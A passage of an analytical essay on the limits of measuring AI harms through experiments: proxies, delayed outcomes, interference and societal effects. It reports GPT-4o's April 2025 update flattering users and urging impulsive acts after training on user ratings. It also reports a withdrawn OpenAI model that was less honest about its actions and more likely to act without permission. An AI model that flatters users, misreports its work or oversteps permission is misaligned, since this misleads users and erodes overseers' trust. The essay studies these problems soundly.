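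Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts a conversation as agreement when the AI rated it severe and a human rated it moderate. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns that Claude's summaries of groups of conversations sometimes overstate safety problems, especially when researchers ask it to name a problem in every conversation. The scale in *Who's in Charge?* avoids that fault by including a rating of "none". Harm can also be missed, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their rates of actual harm are probably too low.

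The harm is also concentrated by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A company that measured only the average across all conversations would dilute the effect with many about software. It could instead limit the experiment to people who had discussed relationships before it began.

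### Counting cases and showing their cause

None of these rates measures an effect of AI. People had psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and some of them now talk to a chatbot during a crisis. A rate of 0.07% could occur whether chatbots harm these people, help them, or make no difference.

Medical records bring researchers closer to the outcome but have the same weakness. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients in Tennessee and found 28, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. For 17 of the 28, it was their first psychotic episode. In Denmark, Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search that found 38 patients for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences,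 including delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Fortune (2026) gives the number of patients searched as nearly 54,000, which makes the rate 0.07%, about five times the Tennessee rate. The Danish count includes more kinds of harm. Both counts depend on clinicians having asked about chatbots and recorded the answer.

Bergson and colleagues say their estimate agrees with OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages showing signs of psychosis or mania. This is weak support, since their estimate is a share of patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages. The researchers also found that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI's May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But far more people were using chatbots by then, so cases would probably have increased with any model. The researchers state that their design cannot establish causation.

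The largest companies have enough users to answer part of the question by randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, detecting a 10% difference between two versions takes about 2.2 million people per group. Each group would be about a quarter of 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A 10% rise across the whole service would mean about 63,000 more people a week showing such signs. Such an experiment could also help explain why moderate and severe cases became more common during 2025, particularly after May, in the conversations with user feedback that Sharma and colleagues studied. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether new models, a change in who gave feedback, or something else was responsible.

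Even a randomised comparison of chatbot versions would be hard to interpret if the company counted signs of distress in conversations. A warmer chatbot may lead people to confide more, which would raise the count without anyone's health getting worse, while a colder one may lower the count by driving distressed users away. This method also can't compare chatbot users with people who have no chatbot, because the control group has no conversations to classify.

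Health records would avoid both problems, but the company would need people's consent to link them to chat accounts. If one person in 10,000 received a first diagnosis of psychosis during the experiment, the company would again need 15.7 million people per group to detect a 10% rise. If nobody became psychotic in a chatbot trial with 1,000 users, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, by the rule of three.

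## Outcomes that are delayed or never measured

Adding users makes a test more precise, but only about the outcome the company chose to measure. Let δ_M be an AI system's true effect on the measured outcome and δ_Y its true effect on the outcome that matters. If a company uses the measured difference between two groups of n people as its estimate of δ_Y, the expected squared error is

(δ_M − δ_Y)² + 2 × SD²/n

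The second term is noise, which shrinks as n grows, but the first term does not depend on n. Suppose the shopping agent's company measures only the prices people pay and finds that users save 5 cents a month. If the agent saves that money by choosing goods that wear out sooner, and replacing them costs 50 cents a month, users lose 45 cents a month overall. Data from a billion users would make the company more certain of the saving without revealing the loss.

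### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

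Before release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The company then ran an A/B test on a small number of users, a step in which it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates this way. Users preferred the responses of the version OpenAI later released and were more likely to return to it daily.

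Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. The release process included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to choose between favourable metrics and the testers' impressions, and it chose the metrics.

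The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI restored a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. An A/B test that used the March version as its control could not have detected flattery that both versions shared.

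If OpenAI had tried to settle the disagreement with its testers by running a larger A/B test, it would have become more confident in releasing the new version, which was the wrong decision. Suppose, for illustration, that users preferred the new version in 52% of side-by-side comparisons. That result is four standard errors from an even split with 10,000 comparisons and 40 with a million.

Vocal users objected as soon as the update became public. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A test with more users might have brought out such complaints earlier, but staff would have had to read them and give them more weight than the ratings.

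Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it was not measuring the most serious possible harms.

### OpenAI's practice since the rollback

OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its fuller account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems like deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

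OpenAI began scoring responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. These are large improvements on a measure that the April test lacked. But the score is a proxy, and if the training score and the evaluation miss the same behaviour, training can improve both without removing that behaviour.

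OpenAI also continued to set usage goals. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company says people return to ChatGPT because it is useful.

A later OpenAI safety report, on GPT-5.5 Instant, describes worse results on a test of emotional reliance as not statistically significant. A non-significant result does not show that the deterioration was small. The company also reviewed its online experiments, saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

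The clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now block its launch came in September 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned debut. The model was better than its predecessors at difficult tasks, but it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. Those faults differ from flattery, so the decision does not show how OpenAI would now treat a model that users like because it flatters them.

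### Conditions for a valid proxy

A proxy outcome is a quick, easily measured outcome that a company uses in place of the one that matters. The biostatistician Ross Prentice gave a formal condition for clinical trials in 1989. Let T be the version of the AI system a person receives, S the proxy and Y the final outcome. S is a valid surrogate for Y only if

distribution of Y given S and T = distribution of Y given S

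Once the analyst knows a person's value of S, knowing which version of the system that person had must not improve the prediction of Y. This condition fails if the system affects Y in any way other than through S.

A proxy can predict the final outcome well and still fail this condition. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether to invest in their business ideas, of which 200 are good and 800 are bad. An honest chatbot encourages the 200 and discourages the 800. Of the people it encourages, 90% give a thumbs-up and half start the business. Of those it discourages, 40% give a thumbs-up and none start. A good business earns its owner $20,000, and a bad one loses $10,000. A flattering chatbot encourages everyone.

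| | Honest chatbot | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users who give a thumbs-up | 50% | 90% |
| Average result per user | $2,000 gain | $2,000 loss |
| Average result among thumbs-up users | $3,600 gain | $2,000 loss |
| Average result among other users | $400 gain | $2,000 loss |

With only the honest chatbot's data, an analyst would find that users who gave a thumbs-up gained $3,200 more than those who did not, and would predict that raising the thumbs-up rate from 50% to 90% would add $1,280 per user. The flattering chatbot actually makes users $4,000 worse off. The third row shows that Prentice's condition is violated, because people who gave the same rating had very different results depending on which chatbot they used.

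The relationship between S and Y must also be the same in the experiment as in the data the analyst used to estimate it. Training an AI system on the proxy makes this less likely. If thumbs-up ratings used to reflect accurate answers, but a model trained on those ratings learns to get them through flattery, the old relationship between ratings and accuracy no longer holds for that model.

### Large experiments with a weak proxy

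Companies often use proxies even when they can measure the main outcome, because the proxy responds more strongly to changes in the product. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studied this at Netflix, where the main metric was plays and the proxy was clicks, which happen earlier. Of the 50 new versions tested in 15 experiments, about 60% had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays.

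Chou simulated a rule that approves a change whenever the proxy rises significantly. The rule should approve 5% of changes that have no effect on the main metric. It approved many more, and the error rate rose with the size of the experiment unless true effects on the two metrics were perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, Chou's settings imply an error rate of about 28% with 1,000 people per group and 45% with 20,000. A change that has no effect on the main metric usually still moves the proxy a little, up or down, and a large enough experiment detects every upward movement, so the error rate approaches 50% as experiments grow.

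Chou's remedy is to base the decision on a weighted average of the two estimated effects:

blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on main metric

The best weights are roughly proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Here Σ is the covariance of true effects on the metrics across past experiments, Ω is the noise from differences between people, Γ is the covariance of each metric's true effects with those on the main metric, and z is the significance threshold in standard errors. As n grows, the noise term shrinks toward zero and all the weight moves to the main metric. At Netflix, experiments with fewer than about 2 million people per group should rely entirely on clicks. At 5 million, the typical size, clicks get 52% of the weight, and at 25 million they get about 10%.

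The Netflix data also show why companies keep using proxies. Decisions based on clicks alone led to better results on plays than decisions based on plays alone, even in the largest experiments. But blending a proxy with the main outcome requires a company to measure that outcome and to have past experiments that resemble the new one. OpenAI could not have done this with its April metrics because it did not record the main outcome.

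### The wait for fraud and loan outcomes

In some uses of AI, the company eventually learns the outcome of a decision but has to make many more decisions before then. A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer reports it. A lender may wait a year to see whether a borrower repays.

Suppose a lender's new AI system raises the default rate from 5% to 6%, and each default costs $5,000. The extra loss averages $50 per loan. The new system approves 10,000 loans a month, while the old system approves another 10,000 for comparison. One month of loans is enough to detect the difference with nearly 90% power, but only after the borrowers have had a year to repay. Doubling the number of loans would not shorten this wait. By the end of it, the new system has approved 130,000 loans and cost the lender an extra $6.5 million.

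The lender will also never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the system wrongly refuses good borrowers, the harm does not appear in the repayment data unless the lender randomly approves some applicants the system would refuse.

While companies wait for outcomes, they often monitor the inputs to their models. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this approach on 590,540 real online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days of data, then used three kinds of monitor to track the transaction data, the model's scores and the model's uncertainty over five further 30-day periods. The monitors had no information about which transactions were fraudulent.

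| Change that Solozobov introduced | Periods in which the monitors reacted |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three inputs, such as the payment amount | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the inputs and altered fraud labels | 5 of 5 |
| Altered fraud labels only | 0 of 5 |

In the last case, Solozobov relabelled more and more fraudulent transactions as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%. The transactions did not change, so the monitors gave identical readings. This failure follows from the design and would occur with any amount of data. A lender would face the same problem if a recession made people with a given income and credit history less likely to repay, while the applications looked the same.

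The perfect scores in the other two cases came from an easier test than a real company would face. Solozobov counted a change as detected when the monitors' combined score differed enough from the score for the same period without the change. A real company can't make that comparison, because it can't observe the same period without the change. The noise was also artificial, and real changes may be subtler.

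Other signals might shorten the wait. Solozobov proposes comparing several models' predictions, tracking customer complaints, and extrapolating from the earliest outcomes, but did not test these methods. A lender could watch for missed first payments, for example, but this works only if early defaults keep the same relationship to later ones, which is again an assumption about a proxy. Solozobov recommends checking true outcomes at regular intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence the company can tolerate.

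### Learned inattention to advertisements

Some effects take months to appear because people change their habits slowly. Google's search advertising team studied how people learn to ignore ads after seeing many poor ones, or to pay more attention after seeing good ones. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why running an A/B test for longer did not measure this learning.

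Suppose that showing more ads immediately raises clicks by 10%, and that three months of exposure makes people 2% less likely to click on any given ad. The measured effect should drift from 10% down to about 8%. But if holidays and other product changes move the immediate effect between 8% and 12%, nobody can pick out the drift. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for such movements with statistical models, so they changed the experiment in two ways:

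- After the test, both groups saw the same version. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned during the test. This gave reliable results, but only after months of waiting.
- During the test, Google also showed the new version each day to a fresh random sample of people who had almost always seen the old one. On that day, the sample and the long-exposed group saw the same ads, so a difference in clicks again reflected their past exposure.

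In ten tests of different ad loads and rankings, people's willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google used such results to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures of ad quality. The company cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business, although short-term tests might have suggested that more ads meant more money.

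Google checked its proxy model against the outcome it was supposed to predict. Each data point required a separate study, usually with about three months of exposure, so even Google had very few. The team also found changes to page design much harder to model than changes in ad quality, so a proxy validated for one kind of change may not work for another.

The shopping agent's company could use the first design by switching the agent off for a month for everyone in the experiment. If the people who had used the agent then paid more than the control group, they had probably lost the habit of comparing prices. An ordinary test would miss that harm because the agent compares prices for them throughout the test.

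### Long-running holdout groups

A holdout group is a random group of users from whom a company withholds a product, or a series of changes to it, for months or years. It can reveal gradual effects and the combined effect of many small changes. A 21-month experiment at Pandora found that listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month experiment would have suggested.

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a holdout group of users who see almost no ads. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024) to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. The group contained 0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, about 14.5 million people. The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, surveyed 13,449 people in the group and 39,717 users who saw ads. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook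 for a month, and carried out a random 2% of the choices.

The median user wanted $31.95 a month to give up Facebook without ads and $31.04 with ads. The confidence interval for the effect of ads runs from a loss of $3.06 a month to a gain of $1.25. The minimum detectable effect was $3.18, or 10% of the value. Nine years of exposure and a holdout group of 14.5 million people did not make this comparison more sensitive, because the company had to ask people for the outcome and only 13,449 of those without ads answered.

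Users with ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, a difference that was easy to detect. An analyst who used time as a proxy for value would have concluded that ads did substantial harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may draw people to other sites, and they consider time spent a poor proxy.

Holdout groups are expensive. Facebook gives up nearly all the advertising revenue from millions of people. An AI company would have to keep an old model running, and the people in the holdout group would miss later improvements, including safety fixes. If OpenAI had frozen some users on the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it would have kept them on a model that its chief executive considered too sycophantic. A smaller holdout group reduces these losses but can detect only larger harms. With 1% of its 10 million users held out, the shopping agent's company would have an MDE of 89 cents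 in a one-month comparison, almost 18 times the true loss.

Frequent product changes make the results harder to interpret. Suppose the company releases a new version of the agent every month for a year, and six versions cost users 10 cents a month while the other six save them 10 cents. Comparing users' spending over the year with the holdout group's would show no average effect, even though half the versions did harm.

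People also leave during a long experiment. Facebook's survey covered only people who had used the site in the previous 30 days. If ads had driven away the users who disliked them most, those people would be missing from the group with ads but not from the holdout group, and the survey would understate the harm. Google's results could have a similar bias because it tracked people by cookies, small files in their browsers, and people whose cookies last for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues think this did not explain their results, partly because ad quality predicted those results well.

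Analysts usually protect against this by keeping everyone in the analysis, including those who quit, so that the groups remain comparable. This requires data on people who no longer use the product, and it makes the average effect smaller. If a quarter of the shopping agent's users quit and pay ordinary prices, the average loss falls from 5 cents to 3.75 cents, and the company needs about 1.8 times as many people to detect it.

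## Harms that reach the control group too

Comparison with a control group accurately measures the shopping agent's effects only if the agent does not affect that group. Interference occurs when treating one person affects the outcomes of others, including people in the control group. It is likely in a market because buyers face the same prices and compete for the same goods.

Suppose 10 million people each buy one product a month, and each unit costs the sellers $160. If a 1% price rise reduces a seller's sales by e%, the seller's most profitable price is cost × e/(e − 1). For ordinary buyers, e is 5, which gives a price of $200. For people who use the agents, e is 4.8, because the agents miss some price differences. Sellers cannot tell who uses an agent, so they charge everyone the same price.

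| Buyers with the agent | Price with the agent | Price without it | Measured difference | True loss per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $200.00 | – | $0 |
| Half | $201.03 | $201.03 | $0 | $1.03 |
| All | $202.11 | – | – | $2.11 |

An experiment on half of the buyers would find no difference, even though all 10 million are paying $1.03 too much, a total of $10.3 million a month. Releasing the agent to everyone would double the loss. A larger experiment would not detect the harm either, because the true difference between the groups is zero.

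Agents could also push prices down. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyses a model in which sellers adjust their prices to AI shopping assistants, and in one version consumers always gain. An ordinary experiment could miss that benefit for the same reason.

Petrol stations are a real example of a harm that such experiments would miss. In a working paper on pricing algorithms at German stations, Assad compared whole markets and found that in those with two stations, profit margins did not change when only one adopted an algorithm but rose by 28% when both did. A trial that gave the algorithm to one station in each market would have shown no change in margins. Comparing customers within a market where both stations had it would also have missed the increase, because all of them faced the higher margins.

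Interference can also exaggerate an effect. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Airbnb charged some hosts higher fees. When guests avoid those hosts, some book with hosts in the control group instead, so the difference between the groups overstates how many bookings would be lost if all hosts paid higher fees. The researchers grouped similar listings into clusters, then randomised hosts individually in 25% of the clusters and randomised the other 75% as whole clusters. The experiment that randomised hosts individually showed a loss of 0.345 bookings per listing, at least a fifth of which was due to interference.

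### Randomising whole cities

The usual remedy is to randomise groups of people instead of individuals. The company divides people into groups, such as cities, so that most influence stays inside a group. It then gives the agent to everyone in randomly chosen groups and compares their average outcomes with those of the other groups. If sellers set prices separately for each city, buyers in the agent's cities would pay $202.11, buyers elsewhere would pay $200, and the comparison would show the whole loss. If online sellers set one national price, the comparison would still show no loss.

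Varying the share of people treated can reveal interference directly. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on job placement help for educated young people in 235 French labour markets. The researchers randomly set the share of eligible job seekers offered help in each market at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then chose the individuals by lottery. After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains did not last, and they came partly at the expense of job seekers outside the programme, so the net benefit was very small. Comparing individuals within each market would have greatly overstated the programme's benefit.

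Randomising groups greatly reduces statistical power, because people in the same city share employers, shops and local news. As with repeated purchases by one person, the variance of the comparison grows by a factor called the design effect, where ρ is the correlation between two people in the same group and m is the number of people per group:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 100 million users live in 100 cities of a million each, and the intracluster correlation ρ is only 0.001. The design effect is about 1,001, so the users provide as much information as about 100,000 independent people. With a standard deviation of $100, the minimum detectable effect rises from 6 cents to $1.77.

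Larger cities would not help, because ρ is also the share of the variance that lies between cities. If ρ is 0.001, city averages have an SD of about $3.16, however many people live in each city.

The assumed ρ may be too low. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* cites a review of 1,039 such correlations from studies in primary care, which found a typical value of 0.01. ρ may well be lower across a whole city than among patients of one medical practice, but if it were 0.01, the 100 cities would provide only as much information as 10,000 independent people, and the MDE would be $5.60.

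Using more and smaller groups restores much of the power. If the same users lived in 10,000 towns of 10,000 people, they would provide as much information as about 9 million independent people, and the MDE would be 19 cents. But people in small towns do more of their business outside their town, which brings back the interference. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) simulated this trade-off with Airbnb data. Randomising clusters removed up to 62% of the bias but made the estimates significantly noisier.

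### Switching a system on and off

A company that operates in few cities can use each one repeatedly in a switchback experiment. It divides time into periods, such as hours, and randomly turns the new system on or off in each city for each period. Everyone in a city has the same system at any moment, so a price rise affects them all together. The analyst then compares the periods when the system was on with those when it was off.

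*Powerful Switchback Experiments* gives a formula for the noise in this comparison. Call one city in one period a cell. Then

variance ≈ 4σ²/N + 4σ_s²(1 + cv²)/(number of cells)

Here N is the number of observations, σ² is their variance, and σ_s² is the part of that variance that comes from differences between places and times, such as a rainstorm that delays every delivery. The term cv is the SD of the cell sizes divided by their mean.

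The first term is the variance of an ordinary experiment, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. The second depends on the number of cells, so adding orders to each cell does not reduce it. In an example with 20 observations per cell, a cv of 1.5 and a fifth of the variance coming from places and times, a switchback needs 14 times as much data as an ordinary experiment. In simulations of typical conditions, the formula's error averaged between about 2% and 7%.

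Weighting every cell equally cuts the variance in that example by more than half. Even so, an experiment that switched 100 delivery zones hourly for a week could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.02 SDs, however many orders the zones handled. The shopping agent's 5-cent loss is 0.0005 SDs, about one-fortieth of that limit.

The method also requires the system's effects to fade soon after it is switched off. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes carryover, where effects persist into later periods, as interference across time. Longer periods give earlier effects time to fade but leave fewer cells to compare. Holtz and colleagues consider switchbacks hard to use at Airbnb because guests often return to the site over days or weeks before booking. Testing for carryover may not settle whether the periods are long enough. *Randomization Tests in Switchback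 Experiments* (2026) notes that such tests can have low power, for example when effects at different delays cancel out.

Switchback experiments are especially poor at detecting slow harms. If people gradually lose the habit of comparing prices, they do not regain it in the hours when the agent is off, so the on and off periods contain the same harm.

### Modelling the network

People on a social network influence one another whichever groups a company assigns them to. Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, simulated this on artificial networks of up to a billion users. Each simulated user posts a baseline amount, posts more if they have the new feature, and posts still more when their friends post more.

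Let s be the number of extra posts a person makes when each of their friends makes one more. If the feature directly causes one extra post per person, friends respond with s more, their friends respond with s² more, and so on. After a full launch the total is

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

In an experiment that randomises individuals, the responses reach people with and without the feature about equally, so they cancel in the comparison. The experiment therefore measures only the one direct post, which is a fraction 1 − s of the launch effect (half if s is 0.5, a tenth if s is 0.9). If the feature were a chatbot and the extra post a false claim, then with an s of 0.9 the company would measure one extra false claim per user when a full launch would cause ten.

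This fraction assumes that people have similar numbers of friends. On such networks, it was the same with 10,000 users as with 100 million, and it did not change with the share of users treated or the length of the experiment. Adjusting for past behaviour with CUPED made the estimate more precise but did not change the gap, because the adjusted comparison still measures only the direct effect. Trencséni chose the values of s, so the simulations do not show how strong these responses are on real networks.

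Randomising clusters of friends brings the measured effect closer to the launch effect. If a share φ of friendships lies inside the clusters, the experiment measures about (1 − s)/(1 − sφ) of the launch effect. When s is 0.5, keeping 90% of friendships inside clusters raises that fraction from 50% to 91%.

The company can instead estimate s from records of who sees whose posts, then use s to calculate the launch effect. In the simulations, this worked well when the records were right. The result was far off when a fifth of the recorded friendships carried no influence and an equal number that did were missing from the records.

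A behaviour that people adopt only once enough of their friends have is harder to study. In Trencséni's simulations, the experiment captured almost the whole launch effect when few users had the feature. When the share of users with the feature passed a critical level, the behaviour spread to nearly everyone, including the control group, and the measured difference almost disappeared. Trencséni recommends running such experiments with the feature given to several shares of users. If the difference shrinks as more people get the feature, the behaviour is probably spreading to the control group.

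### The cost of isolating both sides of a platform

Some platforms try to prevent interference by splitting themselves into separate markets. On a video platform, for example, one group of viewers sees only videos by one group of creators. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how this separation affects viewers at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Every group got the same recommendation system, so any difference between them came from the design of the experiment.

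The researchers gave one random group of 10% of viewers access to 10% of creators, and another group of the same size access to 70%. The first group spent 12.3% less time on new and little-known videos than the second and completed 19.0% fewer of them. In a third group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time was 29.8% lower. The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, but companies run these experiments mainly to study new content.

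A larger platform may not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues model each viewer as watching the best match among the available videos. If exceptionally good matches are common enough, in the sense that match quality has a heavy-tailed distribution, keeping a share p of the videos reduces the quality of the best match by

1 − p^(1/α)

where α describes the tail. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula. With the α that fits Snap's data on completed videos, each group would need about 62% of the platform to keep the loss below 5%. Two separate groups cannot both have 62%. The data cannot confirm that the tail is heavy, however, and with other distributions the loss does shrink as the platform grows, though sometimes very slowly.

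In a real experiment, both markets would be equally small, so most of this loss would cancel in the comparison. But the company would be measuring its new system in a poorer market than the one it plans to launch in. A shopping agent that could buy from only a tenth of sellers would find fewer bargains, and it might do more or less harm than it would if it could buy from all of them.

### Changes that reach a whole society

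All of these methods need some people, places or periods that the AI system does not affect, and some changes leave none. If AI-written text changes what most people believe, those who never use AI still live among people with the new beliefs. If employers stop training junior staff because they expect AI to do the work, young people lose a way to learn, even if they don't use AI. A court or tax office that adopts AI changes how it treats everyone.

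Researchers can then compare a society with its own past, but other things change too. Suppose a national index of trust moves up or down by about 2 points a year for reasons unrelated to AI. A comparison of one year before a change with one year after it has a standard error of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, and an MDE of about 8 points. Surveying every citizen would not reduce that figure, because the noise comes from year-to-year changes rather than sampling. In Trencséni's simulations, comparing a whole network before and during a launch gave accurate results when nothing else changed, but even a small drift in how much people posted made the results badly wrong.

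Comparing countries provides more observations. With 50 countries adopting an AI system early and 50 adopting it late, the MDE for the same index would be about 1.6 points. This assumes that a lottery decides who adopts early and that each country's index moves independently. In practice, richer countries may adopt first, and the bias from such differences does not shrink with more data. AI companies also tend to release products in many countries at about the same time. They could preserve a comparison by releasing in a random order, but it would last only until the last countries got the product, and ideas and goods would still cross borders in the meantime.

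### Gradual disempowerment

The most ambitious argument about harms of this kind comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through many small steps, without any AI system trying to seize power:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work.
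2. AI will be able to do more and more of that work, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them.
4. Losing influence in one area weakens people's influence in others. For example, companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby governments.
5. People could eventually become unable to command resources or affect decisions, and might not be able to recover.

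The evidence for step 3 is mostly historical. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, which make up about 60% of American national income. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how strong it would be.

If the argument is right, overseeing individual AI systems by their outcomes would miss the harm. Each system could do what its owner asked and improve every outcome the owner measured. Even national statistics might look good. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage in which output grows quickly and people become richer while their share of economic decisions falls. Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in individual chatbot conversations, and they describe this societal form of disempowerment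 as more permanent and pervasive than what they measured.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly. Their measures include AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the share of popular culture created by humans. They admit that many of the systems they want to measure lack an external reference point. One open research question they list is how to tell whether a rise in AI-made decisions means that people have lost influence or found better tools.

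### Replies to the argument

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a response on the AI Alignment Forum, doubts that everyone would lose power if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Humans would still own the capital, so income that once went to workers would go to human investors, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. It is more likely that a small group of people would become very powerful. Honest AI advisers would also tell leaders that they were losing control, and the leaders could agree to stop. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a counterexample to the argument about capital. It started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

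Others question whether the outcome would be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, used the decline of the aristocracy to suggest that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Better measurement would not settle this dispute, because it is about values.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument describes a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the trend could reverse or lead to open conflict. This is a reasonable criticism of any forecast that simply extends current trends, but public resistance would be an unreliable sign of harm. By Jedlička's own account, people respond to their interpretation of events, which may be mistaken, as when a false rumour causes a run on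 a healthy bank.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also argues that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond as it emerges, with help from powerful AI. Whether they can respond in time depends on how early they detect the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up authority. It suggests that studies over time might reveal the trend sooner.

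Such studies could take many years. Suppose AI causes the trust index from the earlier example to fall by half a point a year, while unrelated events still move it by about 2 points in either direction. Researchers would need about 12 annual readings to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, even if the index would otherwise have had no trend. By then the index would have fallen by more than 5 points. A collapse in wages would be obvious much sooner, even without a control group. Waiting to respond is therefore safer for harms that are large or easy to reverse than for a slow loss of influence that people cannot undo.

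## What experiments on well-being have detected

Well-being is a useful test case for outcome-based oversight. A single post or chatbot reply barely affects anyone, but many people suspect that years of them add up to harm. Researchers have looked for such effects in randomised experiments with between a few hundred and several hundred thousand people.

### Emotional words on Facebook

For one week in January 2012, Facebook secretly changed the news feeds of some English-speaking users to see whether their moods followed those of their friends. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment, which included 689,003 people. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. The feed omitted each such post with a probability between 10% and 90%,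 depending on the user. Each group had a separate control group, whose feeds omitted a similar share of posts at random.

About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted that week, and software counted the emotional words in their posts. When people saw fewer positive posts from friends, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.02 standard deviations. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the effect is about one fewer positive word per person every five weeks. The t-statistic was 5.63, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

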